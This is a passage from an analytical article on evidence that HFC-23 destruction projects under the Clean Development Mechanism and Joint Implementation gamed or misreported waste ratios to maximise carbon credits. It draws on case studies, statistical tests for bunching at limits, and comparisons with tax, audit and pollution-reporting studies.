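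The production cap created a few such comparisons by accident, because some plants reached it early and kept making HCFC-22. Carbon Market Watch found that two of 162 monitoring reports covered a period entirely without credits. They came from project 1105 in China and project 0151 in Mexico, the two plants whose ratios fell well below their cut-offs when they could not earn credits.

### Five months without credits at Changshu Haike

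Project 1105 destroys the waste from an HCFC-22 plant in Changshu, China, that the French chemical company Arkema originally owned. According to JQA, the certifier that assessed the project for registration, the plant has a single production line and makes only HCFC-22, so a switch between products cannot explain a change in its ratio. The cap on the output that could earn credits was 18,106.5 tonnes a year, the plant's 2004 output, and the cut-off was 1.64%, its 2003 ratio. The provincial authorities allowed the plant to make up to 35,000 tonnes a year, almost twice the cap.

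The plant's entry in the UN register, UNFCCC's *Changshu Haike HFC 23 Decomposition Project*, shows 2,380,535 credits for the five months before 1 December 2008, none from then through 30 April 2009, and 839,272 for the next two months. The CDM Meth Panel found that during the five months without credits, the waste ratio averaged 1.1% while HCFC-22 output stayed in the plant's typical range.

The plant could earn about 3.47 million credits a year by producing at its cap and at the cut-off ratio of 1.64% (18,106.5 × 1.64% × 11,700). At a ratio of 1.1%, it would have earned 2.33 million. If the plant would have run at 1.1% without the credits, the extra 1.14 million credits a year, about a third of the total, were for gas that the operator made only to destroy.

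The plant collected the maximum in at least one year. UNFCCC's three entries covering May 2010 to April 2011 add up to 3,473,166 credits, about 1,100 below the limit because of the small deduction for emissions from the destruction process.

The Environmental Investigation Agency gave a higher estimate of the excess, writing that the ratio was about 200% higher in the rest of the year and that the plant received around twice as many credits as it would have at 1.1%. A ratio 200% higher would be 3.3%, but the Meth Panel plotted the plant's ratios on a scale that ends at 2.5%, so the Agency probably meant 200% of 1.1%, or 2.2%. The plant may well have made twice as much waste, but it could not have earned twice as many credits, because the rules allowed no credits for waste above 1.64%.

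### Other explanations for the low ratio

Output was normal, so a light load is unlikely to have caused the fall. Winter weather is also unlikely. The plant was below its cap the following winter and earned 797,183 credits for December 2009 and January 2010, according to UNFCCC. Carbon Market Watch says the plant's ratio was above the cut-off whenever it could earn credits, which would include those months.

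The catalyst also affects the ratio, and is harder to dismiss as an explanation. JQA says the plant had raised its output by packing more catalyst into the reactor. A manager might sensibly change the catalyst in December, when the plant could stop without losing credits. If fresh catalyst makes less HFC-23, the ratio would have fallen without anyone intending it. It would then have risen gradually as the catalyst aged, instead of jumping when the new crediting year began. A single five-month average cannot show whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

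The operator might also have vented some of the HFC-23. In a later note, Carbon Market Watch said that some plants, which it did not name, appeared to vent HFC-23 that could not earn credits and destroy only the rest. If the operator of project 1105 had vented gas upstream of the flow meter that winter, the recorded ratio would have dropped even though the reactor made as much HFC-23 as before. JQA says the plant measured its ratio in the tail gas from the production line, which makes such venting less likely but doesn't rule it out. Hydrogen fluoride purchases would be a poor check, because a real fall in the ratio from 2.2 to 1.1% would reduce the plant's use of hydrogen fluoride by only about 2%.

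The number of credits makes it unlikely that the true ratio was always about 1.1% and that the operator inflated the reported ratio whenever credits were at stake, for instance by understating HCFC-22 output. From May to October 2010 the plant earned 3,233,472 credits, for which it had to destroy at least 276 tonnes of HFC-23. At 1.1%, that much waste would require about 25,100 tonnes of HCFC-22 in six months, 42% more than the plant's permit allowed. If the plant stayed within its permit, the true ratio was at least 1.57%. To fake the higher ratio, the operator would have had to exceed the permit by a wide margin or falsify the HFC-23 readings, which were closely checked.

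The 1.1% is credible because the operator had nothing to gain by reporting it, and an operator who was inventing figures would have reported a higher one. Under the May 2008 guidance, a plant could lose credits if its ratio was low after the cap, although Carbon Market Watch wrote that the CDM gave operators no reason to run a plant in any particular way during these periods. With steady output and five months at 1.1%, project 1105 would have needed about 2.0% in the preceding seven months to keep all of its credits.

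So the fall was probably real. It is much less certain that the plant's ratio would have been 1.1% without the CDM. The plant had also earned no credits from 2002 to 2004, and its ratio then was 1.64 to 1.87%. By that standard, none of its credits were excess. The 1.1% figure has the advantage of being more recent, and it comes from a time when the line was producing far more. But the CDM itself may have pushed it down. Without the CDM, an operator would vent the HFC-23 and lose only product. An operator who kept destroying the gas during those five months also had to pay for the destruction, and so had a stronger reason to keep the ratio low.

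The 1.1% figure is good evidence of what this plant could achieve. The one-third figure is better read as the top of a range for its excess credits, starting from zero, than as a central estimate.

Carbon Market Watch used the figure to argue that no plant should earn credits for a ratio above 1%. There is reason for caution, because the group itself notes that newer plants tend to have lower ratios and swing plants higher ones. Project 1105 started production in 2000 and was not a swing plant. It also had the lowest cut-off in the scheme, so its ratio was already unusually low before it joined.

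### Two weeks without credits at Quimobásicos

Project 0151, the Quimobásicos plant in Mexico, is a much weaker case. Its ratios were 2.46% in 2002, 2.53% in 2003 and 2.44% in 2004, so its cut-off is 2.44%. Its crediting year starts on 14 June, and UNFCCC's *Quimobásicos HFC Recovery and Decomposition Project* lists a period without credits from 31 May to 13 June 2008. The fall Carbon Market Watch reported in the ratio therefore covers only 14 days.

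The plant's load may also have changed. Project 0151 was one of the two plants that met Munnings and colleagues' test for a production halt after the cap. If the halt was under way in early June 2008, the reactor was running under very different conditions, which alone could have changed the ratio. Project 1105's five months are a far better comparison because its operator kept production going.

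The plant went without credits again for 45 days, from 30 April to 13 June 2009. This would have allowed a longer test, but UNFCCC did not complete that entry until August 2011, too late for Carbon Market Watch's analysis. There were probably other uncredited weeks, because the plant seems to have reached its cap in each of the four crediting years from June 2008 to June 2012, earning between 2.10 and 2.14 million credits each year. It earned 722,217 credits in the three months to the end of February 2012, but only 153,227 in the next three and a half months. Most of that spring was probably uncredited, but the monitoring report combined the credited and uncredited weeks.

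Schneider wrote in the abstract of the 2011 article that plants produced "significantly less HFC-23" when they could claim no credits. Calel called the article's evidence compelling, but on this point it consists of two periods at two plants. If a plant's ratio in any given period is as likely to be below its usual level as above it, both readings would be low by chance one time in four, so the direction of the change is weak evidence. The size of the fall at project 1105 is more persuasive, because the plant's ratio dropped to a third below the lowest yearly ratio in its records for 2002 to 2004.

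### Russian plants that dropped the limits

A few years later, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied a case in which the incentive grew. Joint Implementation, the CDM's sister scheme, issued credits for projects in countries that had Kyoto targets. The host country could approve projects and issue credits itself. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that 97% of the credits were issued without international oversight. Russia had three large waste gas projects at two chemical sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm.

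Each of the two sites had one plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes in the off-gas during production, so it is a waste as well as a product. A tonne of it counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about twice as much as a tonne of HFC-23.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two projects, covering the SF6 plant at Kirov and both HCFC-22 plants, calculated their credits for 2008 and 2009 with AM0001 and its safeguards. In June 2011 they switched to a method without those safeguards and applied it retroactively from 1 January 2010. The remaining project, for SF6 at Perm, won approval in 2011 or 2012, claimed credits back to 1 January 2008, and never had safeguards.

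At the three plants that had been under AM0001, waste rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 to levels they had never reported before, and it stayed high. Kollmuss and colleagues attribute most of the increase to a higher waste ratio, not to higher output. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste at the SF6 plant in Perm was 16.9% of useful production between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before. The default figure in international guidelines is 0.2% for ordinary SF6 and 8% for highly purified grades, and most of that 8% comes from handling the gas, not from making it.

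Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that 28 to 33 million of the credits were excess, or 66 to 79% of those issued for periods without safeguards. The plants earned roughly three to five times as many credits as they should have. At project 1105, where the cut-off still applied, the multiple was at most 1.5. These are different plants and partly different gases, but the contrast suggests that AM0001's limits did restrain operators, even if they set the credited ratio too high. Credits still sold for more than €10 in mid-2011, and at €10 each the excess would have been worth about €300 million.

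Some objections to the earlier cases do not apply to the Russian data. The change lasted well over a year instead of weeks or months, and it affected two products made by different processes. An ageing catalyst at one plant could not explain simultaneous jumps at two sites. Growing demand could not explain most of the increase either, because the ratio rose more than output did.

The four plants are not independent observations, however, because one management decision could have changed all of them. Scientific American gives the later name of the Kirov site as HaloPolymer Kirovo-Chepetsk, so both sites appear to have belonged to the same group. The operators also helped choose when the rules changed, since they removed the safeguards themselves, according to Davis (2015) in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*. This supports the view that they understood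 the incentive, but they could also have timed the switch to coincide with another change at the plants. There was no comparison group of Russian plants without credits. One smaller HFC-23 project applied but was never registered, and its records, if any exist, would be valuable.

A before-and-after comparison also needs reliable earlier figures, and the ones available here are poor. The public register lacks the 2008 and 2009 monitoring reports for both older projects. It also lacks the Perm project's report for the first quarter of 2011, just before the jump. For SF6 at Perm, Schneider and Kollmuss took the historical level from Russia's national emissions inventory. If the operators had previously vented part of the waste without measuring it, capturing and metering all of it would have looked like an increase in waste.

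Misreporting is a more serious possibility here than at project 1105. According to the original project documents, both sites had been destroying some of their HFC-23 before the projects began. In 2011 the operators said this was inaccurate and that they had destroyed none, a change that increased the emission cuts they could claim. One auditor, Det Norske Veritas, had confirmed the first account, and another, Bureau Veritas, confirmed the second, so at least one of them confirmed a wrong account. In some periods the reports also show more HFC-23 destroyed than generated, and from 2012 the Perm project's reports no longer include the amount generated.

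The SF6 figures from Perm are the hardest to explain as gaming. The waste ratio was already high from 2008 to 2010, but the project only won approval in 2011 or 2012, and managers could not go back and change how the plant had run. They may have expected credits all along, since the Kirov site was already earning them for SF6. Otherwise, someone may have produced or altered the figures later, when they knew what each tonne would be worth.

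Kollmuss told the BBC, "As researchers we can not prove the fraud," in a report that The Daily Star reprinted as *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre replied that auditors had validated all the projects and that the projects had followed the rules. His reply would be a fair defence against a charge of gaming, but not against a charge of false reporting, because the same auditors had accepted reports in which plants destroyed more gas than they made.

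## Formal statistical tests for clustering at a limit

Carbon Market Watch called it "statistically very unlikely" that chance explained the ratios, but did not calculate a probability. Calel credits the 2011 journal version with "systematic empirical analysis" and mentions no formal test in it. Economists have tests for clustering at a limit, mostly developed for tax records.

### Kinks and notches

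A limit's effect on behaviour depends on whether it is a kink, where the reward for one more unit changes but the total reward does not jump, or a notch, where the total reward jumps.

Suppose a country taxes incomes up to 300,000 rupees at 5%, and taxes the whole of any higher income at 7.5%. Someone who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, while someone who earns 305,000 keeps only 282,125 and would have to earn more than about 308,100 to keep more than 285,000. This kind of jump in the total tax owed is called a notch, and we would expect unusually many people to have incomes just below 300,000, with a gap just above.

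*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found both in Pakistani income tax records for 2006 to 2008. But about 90% of the wage earners who would have been better off earning less did not respond, so even a strong incentive can leave only a faint pattern. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule that in effect replaced each notch with kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was small and not statistically significant.

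The HFC-23 rules created kinks. Under the formula in AM0001, a plant making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a 3% cut-off earns 3.498 million credits at a ratio of 2.99%, 3.510 million at 3.00%, and still 3.510 million at 3.01%. Nothing jumps. The output cap works the same way, since credits level off there too. If the CDM Executive Board had instead refused all credits to any plant above 3%, it would have created a notch, and operators would have stayed below the limit instead of just above it. (A compute threshold, where a legal duty begins all at once, is a notch.)

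The kink at the cut-off was far sharper than an ordinary tax kink, so it could explain much of the clustering even though kinks barely show up in Pakistani tax data. An extra kilogram of HFC-23 was highly profitable below the cut-off and lost money above it, whereas a taxpayer who crosses into a higher bracket only keeps a little less of each extra rupee.

### The bunching estimator

The usual way to measure bunching at a kink comes from a 2010 paper by Emmanuel Saez, and Kleven and Waseem extended it to notches. In its common form, the analyst sorts the observations into narrow bins, sets aside the bins next to the limit, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and extends the curve across the gap. The curve estimates what people would have done without the limit. If it predicts 20 observations in a bin that holds 65, the excess is 45.

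At a notch, the analyst can also count the observations missing from the other side of the limit. This helps because many people may fail to respond to a limit out of habit or inattention. Kleven and Waseem point out that, at a kink, strong responses held back by such frictions can produce the same bunching as weak responses without frictions.

For the HFC-23 plants, one would sort by each plant's distance from its own cut-off, but 17 plants are too few to fit a curve. The cut-off also came from the plant's own history, so a plant could easily exceed it by chance. Suppose a plant's ratio varies randomly from year to year with no trend. A fourth year is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so it has a three in four chance of exceeding the lowest of the first three. With each cut-off set at that lowest year, we'd expect about 13 of 17 plants to run above their cut-offs even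 if no operator responded to the credits. The 3% ceiling raises the expected number further.

So it isn't suspicious that most plants were above their cut-offs. What needs explaining is how close they were.

### The density discontinuity test

The other standard test, which Justin McCrary published in 2008, looks for a sudden step in the distribution instead of a hump. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe how it works. The analyst makes a fine histogram, fits a line to the bars on each side of the limit separately, and compares the heights at which the two lines reach it:

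θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

Without manipulation, the distribution should pass smoothly through the limit and θ should be close to zero. The standard error depends on how many observations lie nearby. Writing N₊ and N₋ for the approximate numbers within one bandwidth (the width of the window used for fitting) above and below the limit, it is about

√(4.8 × (1/N₊ + 1/N₋))

If a city has 400 days just below a pollution limit and 300 just above, θ is −0.29 and its standard error is 0.17. Their ratio is −1.72, which is a significant drop at the usual 5% level because it is below the one-sided threshold of −1.645. If 11 plants were just above their cut-offs and three just below, the imbalance would be much larger, with θ at 1.30, but the standard error would be 1.43, so the difference wouldn't be significant. The formula is a large-sample approximation and shouldn't be trusted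 with 14 plants, but it gives a fair idea of how little the test could detect.

### How likely is the pattern by chance?

With so few plants, a direct calculation is more useful. Let p be the chance that a plant's ratio would fall just above its cut-off if the operator ignored the credits. The chance that at least 11 of 17 plants would do so is then

P = Σ C(17, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 11 to k = 17

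where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of 17. This requires several assumptions:

- "Just above" means between 0 and 0.1 percentage points above the plant's own cut-off. Carbon Market Watch wrote only that the plants "just met or slightly exceeded" it.
- Each plant counts once, however many reports it filed.
- The plants are independent of one another.
- All of them have the same p.

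The result depends almost entirely on p, as the table shows for three ways of choosing it.

| If operators had ignored the credits, ratios would have been | p | Chance of 11 or more out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the historical range, 1.64 to 5.44% | 2.6% | 1 in 22 trillion |
| Spread around each plant's own 2002–2004 record | 26% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Mostly unchanged from 2004 | 70% | 3 in 4 |

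In the first row, p is 0.1 divided by 3.8, the width of the range in percentage points. This calculation makes the pattern look impossible, but it's a poor one because it treats every value from 1.64 to 5.44% as equally likely. A plant keeps the same reactor for years, so if it had been running at 2.4%, some values were more likely than others. Many plants were also near 3% to begin with.

The second row uses the yearly ratios set out earlier for nine of the eleven plants. For each plant, p is calculated from the mean and spread of its three yearly ratios, using Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom to allow for the small sample. The chance of landing just above the cut-off varies widely, from 0.7% for project 193 and 2% for project 549 to 52% for project 868 and 89% for project 550. The average is 26%, and the calculation assumes the same average for the other eight plants.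 That is probably too high, since these nine plants all did land there, so the true chance of this clustering may be below 1 in 1,100. However, the 0.1-point width was chosen after the pattern was known, which makes chance look like a less plausible explanation than it should.

The third row shows the result if seven plants in ten would have stayed within 0.1 points above their cut-offs by carrying on as in 2004. Seven of the nine plants were already that close, which is a slightly higher share. In that case, eleven or more plants just above their cut-offs is the expected result.

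The second row seems the most reasonable. The third allows too little for ordinary variation within a plant, and most ratios had been falling before the credits began. Someone who thinks the plants had stabilized by 2004 would choose a value between the second and third rows. Either way, the evidence against chance comes from a few plants, mainly projects 193 and 549, not from all eleven.

### Why 163 reports are not 163 observations

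Running the same calculation on all the monitoring reports would overstate the evidence, because the reports are not independent. Successive reports describe the same reactor, often with the same catalyst, so if a plant would have run at 3.05% anyway, its tenth report at 3.05% adds almost no evidence. If the same share of 163 reports were just above the cut-off, treating each as an independent draw with p at 26% would put the chance of a share that high at less than one in a hundred billion billion.

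A standard correction divides the number of reports by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports per plant and ρ is the correlation between reports from the same plant. Here m is about 9.6, so the 163 reports are equivalent to about 19 independent ones if ρ is 0.9, or about 31 if ρ is 0.5.

The crediting rules also linked reports from the same crediting year. Credits depended on running totals for that year, so an operator whose first report showed a low ratio had a reason to run higher in the next one. Reports from the same year can therefore differ because the operator is aiming at the limit, and a simple correlation does not capture that.

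The plants may not be fully independent either. If several used similar equipment or took advice from the same consultants, the effective number of independent plants would be below 17.

### Ruling out chance leaves the cause open

If the figure of 1 in 1,100 is correct, it is evidence against luck, but it doesn't show whether managers adjusted the reactor, somebody adjusted the records, or the plants' technology happened to stop improving at about the same level.

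Separating gaming from misreporting requires a second source of data. Kleven and Waseem had one for wage earners, because employers also reported the wages they paid. By comparing bunching in those reports with bunching in taxable income, they estimated that about two thirds of the response was real and the rest was due to reporting. In the terms used for the refrigerant plants, the pattern was a mixture of gaming and misreporting. A bunching estimate from the tax returns alone could not have shown the proportions.

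### Gujarat, where engineers measured again

The clearest check on what clustering at a limit means comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but actually taking all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

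Independent engineering colleges then measured the same pollutants at the same places. The limit for particulates in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the control group's results looked like this:

| Particulate readings, control plants | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75 and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Duflo and colleagues point out that the auditors' readings alone could have had two innocent explanations. Factories might have been spending just enough on pollution control to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level they could narrowly meet. Both have close parallels at the HFC-23 plants, where managers may have steered the ratio to the cut-off and the Board had based the cut-off on past ratios. In Gujarat, either explanation would have made the engineers' readings cluster at the limit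 too, but they did not. Across all pollutants, auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers to report a reading within the limit.

One weakness of this comparison is that auditors arranged their visits in advance, while the engineers came unannounced, typically about ten days later in the treatment group. A factory could have run its filters only for the audit, which would be gaming rather than false reporting. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors did, and a clean factory would have no reason to look dirtier on audit day. The readings make more sense if many auditors never took a sample and wrote down a plausible number just under the limit.

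Results from the treatment group support this. For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees each from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of their readings, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. The share of particulate readings just below the limit fell to 39%, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements, and false reports of compliance across all pollutants fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported higher pollution at the treatment plants, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people. The treatment plants also cut their actual emissions.

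In Gujarat, the bunching did reveal a large amount of misreporting. But 39% was still well above 14%, so less bunching doesn't prove that the remaining reports are honest.

### Chinese cities and the blue-sky day

From 2001 to 2010, Chinese city governments reported their own air quality daily, and higher officials counted the "blue-sky days" on which an air pollution index was 100 or lower. A city earned full marks for air quality if at least 85% of its days qualified. The limit was a notch for any single day, because a city lost credit for the whole day if the index was even slightly above 100.

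Ghanem and Zhang obtained the daily pollutant concentrations behind the index for 113 cities, roughly 3,650 days for a city with a complete record. They used the concentrations instead of the index because the index formula changes slope at certain points, which can create a step in the distribution even when every reading is honest. They applied McCrary's test to each city's figures for PM10, the coarse particles responsible for about three quarters of the days that failed.

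Ghanem and Zhang found a significant drop at the limit in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about six. In the published version (2014), they put the share at about half. Artificial limits above and below the real one produced no such drops, apart from a few unreliable results where data were sparse. For sulphur dioxide, which caused only 9% of the failed days and so gave officials less reason to cheat, they found drops in 23% of cities.

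Ghanem and Zhang also argued that the drops pointed to misreporting. A city that closed factories to get more blue-sky days would shift its readings downwards and might create a hump below the limit, but random changes in the weather would blur the edge. Only someone who changed or discarded readings after seeing them could produce a sharp step.

This argument doesn't apply to the refrigerant plants. Their operators controlled the ratio much more closely than a mayor can control air quality, and because the cut-off applied to a running total, they could make up for a low ratio early in the year by raising it later. A sharp edge in the yearly ratios could therefore come from operators who gamed the ratio but reported it truthfully. Daily ratios wouldn't resolve this, because no limit applied to a single day.

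The Chinese data could be checked a few years later, because between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the cities' monitors to a system that sent readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose at once by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. The PM10 instruments hadn't changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had probably been that dirty all along. The paper found no bunching at the limits after the switch.

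This confirms the general suspicion, but it doesn't show that the density test picked out the right cities. In the 74 cities with good enough data, Greenstone and colleagues found significant under-reporting in 33, or 45%. That is close to Ghanem and Zhang's share, but Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, while Ghanem and Zhang's evidence was stronger in richer ones. The periods and samples differ, which may explain some of this difference. The tests also measure different things. McCrary's test responds to readings moved across the limit, and a larger test statistic means more confidence that there is a step, not more manipulation. Ghanem and Zhang acknowledged that an official who took a fixed amount off every reading would shift the whole distribution and leave no step. Comparing readings from before and after automation would detect that kind of manipulation.

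Greenstone and colleagues' approach is in some ways a better model for the HFC-23 records than a test for clustering. It requires a known date on which the incentive or the monitoring changes, and every plant had one each year, when its production cap reset. Project 767's restart on 1 May is one example of the pattern to test for. With daily output from all 17 plants and their different starting dates, one could check whether production regularly jumped on the first day of the crediting year. This would not require guessing how the ratios would have been distributed without credits.

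## The UN investigation and the rival explanations

In August 2010 the CDM's regulators asked for records that could have supported a similar test. Three members of the Executive Board requested reviews of five projects' applications for credits. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the operators had to supply monthly HCFC-22 output and sales from 2000 onward, say whether they had stored or destroyed any refrigerant, and explain every change in their waste ratios. Output from the years before the credits would show whether a plant had always closed at the same time of year, which one must know to tell maintenance from a response to the cap.

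The CDM Meth Panel, which advises the Board, had prompted this in June. The panel did not accuse any operator in its note counting twelve plants that stopped at their caps. It acknowledged that operators save fluorine by making less HFC-23, but added that AM0001 took no account of plants becoming cleaner, and that the credits gave owners a reason to keep old plants running and not to improve them during a refit. The panel wanted to study, among other things, whether operators were adjusting the process to raise w, and the Board told it to go ahead at the end of July.

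By 25 August the Board had held back more than 9 million credits from six projects. A UN spokesman, David Abbass, denied any gaming in Inside Climate News's *World Bank Caught in Controversy Over Suspect Carbon Credits*, saying the rules tied credits to historical production. His argument rebuts the claim that plants could expand without limit to earn credits, but not the claim that they aimed for the limits. Carbon Market Watch's *Mistaken issuance of HFC-23 credits* (2010) reports that, despite the hold, an Indian plant received more than 800,000 credits on 12 November, possibly by mistake.

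### What the panel concluded

The panel finished its study in November. The CDM Executive Board published the executive summary, in which the panel wrote that the allegations were "correct for the specific instance" but "not universal behavior", since some projects did the opposite. The panel also identified circumstances in which AM0001 would credit more waste than a plant would have made without the CDM. It could not rule out that they had occurred, but it lacked accurate enough information to determine at which plants.

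So the panel confirmed the patterns at particular plants but did not establish what any of those plants would have done without the credits. It concluded that operators of many plants could control and lower the waste ratio, that the credits strongly discouraged them from lowering it further, and that ratios rarely fell below the cut-off. On output, it found the evidence of inflated baselines inconclusive and thought it unlikely that plants were making refrigerant mainly to produce the waste.

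The Board asked its secretariat to publish the full report by 10 December, with confidential data removed. Carbon Market Watch complained in *Publishing of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* (2011) that the report had still not appeared a month after that deadline. Bloomberg obtained a document that appeared to be the report, and Eco-Business' *China denies breach of carbon credit rules cited in confidential documents* carries Bloomberg's account. Of the 16 plants analysed, 11 produced less HCFC-22 after reaching their caps and five produced more. Waste ratios were lower after the cap at ten plants and higher at six. The document described these results as inconclusive.

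That is fair for a simple count. If each plant's output and ratio were equally likely to rise or fall after it reached its cap, at least 11 of 16 plants would reduce output about one time in ten, and at least ten would have lower ratios almost one time in four. But a count gives a 1% dip the same weight as a shutdown. The ratio comparison is also biased towards finding no effect, because from May 2008 a plant that lowered its ratio after reaching the cap could lose credits it had already earned.

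The document also suggests why the panel had counted twelve plants that stopped at the cap when Munnings and colleagues found only two. Most of the plants probably reduced output without stopping. Shandong Dongyue, for example, reduced its output by just 13%.

### A plant that did not get cleaner

The best individual counterexample comes from the World Bank, which ran a fund that was buying credits from projects 306 and 0011 in China. In its June 2010 *Analysis of HCFC-22 Production and Ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22*, the Bank looked at two periods when project 306 claimed no credits, from 26 September to 21 December in 2007 and the same dates in 2009. The waste ratio was 2.89% in the first period and 2.90% in the second, practically the same as when the plant was earning credits.

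The 2009 figure is not very informative. Project 306 made 30% more HCFC-22 than its cap that year. If the operator had lowered the ratio to 2% for the extra output, the year's average would have dropped to about 2.68%, and the plant would have lost roughly 700,000 credits under the May 2008 guidance.

That guidance did not exist in 2007. The operator had nothing to gain from a ratio of 2.89% and kept it anyway, which suggests that this was the plant's normal level after 2004. The operator may still have passed up improvements because of the credits, since the refrigerant saved by a lower ratio was worth little. But the 2007 ratio is evidence against the idea that someone was continually adjusting the plant to stay above 2.88%, and it makes project 1105, whose ratio fell to 1.1% without credits, look less typical.

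Carbon Market Watch counted only two monitoring reports without credits, neither from project 306, so it seems to have missed the 2007 period. There was at least one more period without credits. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Fifty-eighth Meeting Report* (2010) lists zero credits for project 549 from 6 July to 31 October 2009. Project 549 was one of the two plants whose ratios fell from about 4% and settled just above 3%. If it was producing during those four months, its ratio for that period would be a very good test of the rival explanations.

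### Five other explanations

The panel, the World Bank and the Chinese authorities offered several explanations that did not require operators to be making extra waste for credits.

| Explanation | Who offered it | Pattern it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Operators scheduled maintenance after reaching the cap | The panel, a Chinese official, Shandong Dongyue | Output that falls or stops at the cap |
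| The cap was already the plant's peak output | The panel | Yearly output close to the cap |
| Demand for HCFC-22 was growing | The panel, the World Bank | Highest baseline output in 2004, and high output afterwards |
| Catalyst age and plant load changed the ratio | The panel | Ratios that differ between periods |
| Operators chose among several concentration readings | The panel | Ratios that converge on 3% |

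**Maintenance** is the most plausible explanation for falls in output, since plants lose the least by stopping after they reach the cap. The Environmental Investigation Agency pointed to project 767's halt of a month or more, which is long for routine maintenance but possible. The monthly records from 2000 should have settled the matter, but the panel's published summary includes no comparison with the years before the CDM.

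The **peak output** explanation is that a plant already running at full capacity in its best baseline year would struggle to exceed that level later, so its output would end up near the cap even if credits did not influence its managers. This may be true of some plants, but most had room to produce more. According to the document Bloomberg obtained, the 19 plants had a combined capacity of 473,803 tonnes a year and combined caps of 272,289 tonnes, or 57% of capacity. Some of that capacity may have been new. Project 306, for instance, had added a third production line that its CDM project did not cover.

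**Growing demand** is a good explanation for the suspicious fact that 14 of the 19 plants had their highest baseline output in the last year of the baseline period. Some had also converted from CFCs to HCFC-22, which was another reason for output to rise. But strong demand makes a fall in output at the cap harder to explain. Demand was also not always strong. The panel found that Chinese plants, inside and outside the CDM, ran at only about 60 to 70% of capacity in 2008. The panel thought that in such a market, older CDM plants might have produced less without credits and lost sales to newer plants.

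Conditions had changed by 2010, when the same document estimated that the 19 plants produced 334,579 tonnes, 23% more than their combined caps. This is consistent with operators stopping at the cap when refrigerant is unprofitable and producing beyond it when refrigerant sells well. Evidence from 2008 therefore should not be taken as typical of the whole period.

**Catalyst age and load** affect the waste ratio, which is a good reason to be careful about interpreting a fall at a single plant. But they do not explain why a ratio would stay stable, since an ageing catalyst should make it drift, then shift when staff replace the catalyst. Project 306 ran at between 93 and 100% of capacity from 2007 to 2009, and its yearly ratio moved by only 0.01 points. Either these factors hardly mattered at that plant or the operator compensated for them. Yan Li, a manager in China's environment ministry,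 said that technology mainly determined the ratios and that there was very little room for improvement. The 1.1% recorded at project 1105 suggests otherwise, at least for that plant.

**Choosing among readings** is the only explanation under which part of the pattern would be misreporting. The reported concentration is supposed to represent the gas sent for destruction over the whole month, so always picking the highest of several samples would overstate the amount of HFC-23. Nothing in AM0001 prevented plants from doing this.

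The effect was probably small. If repeated readings had a standard deviation of 1% of the true value, reporting the highest of ten would raise the result by about 1.5% on average, turning a true ratio of 2.95% into 2.995%. Choosing the highest reading could help explain why so few ratios fell below the cut-off, but not why projects 193 and 549 fell from about 4% to 3%, since an operator above the cut-off gained nothing by choosing one reading over another.

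### The World Bank's defence

On 5 August, days after the Board ordered the study, the World Bank published a question-and-answer page defending the projects. The Bank called Carbon Market Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic", as Szabo reported in *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, and said the analysis had ignored operating conditions and technical capacity.

The Bank had a large stake in the outcome, because the credits it had contracted to buy for €775 million were worth about €1.76 billion at that month's market prices. The Environmental Investigation Agency complained that the page did not mention the purchases, although the Bank disclosed them elsewhere on its website. The Bank later took the page down, saying that the media had misrepresented it.

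Its main argument was about demand. *World Bank Backs Credits for HFC Projects as UN Boosts Scrutiny* (Carr, 2010) reports that HCFC-22 production in developing countries was growing by 25% a year, that Chinese consumption alone exceeded the capacity of the 11 Chinese CDM plants, and that plants held on average only 3.7% of their production in stock. This is good evidence that customers wanted the refrigerant, but it does not show that these plants would have made as much without credits, because competitors could have supplied the same customers.

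The Bank also said that plants were producing close to their capacity. Its own figures support this for the two projects it was buying from:

| Output as a share of | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 306: cap | 125% | 120% | 130% |
| Project 306: capacity | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Project 0011: cap | 135% | 110% | 106% |
| Project 0011: capacity | 113% | 92% | 89% |

The credits clearly did not limit output at these plants. But these plants exceeded their caps every year, so their behavior doesn't explain why twelve other plants finished at theirs. The Agency objected similarly that the Bank had offered no production data for those twelve.

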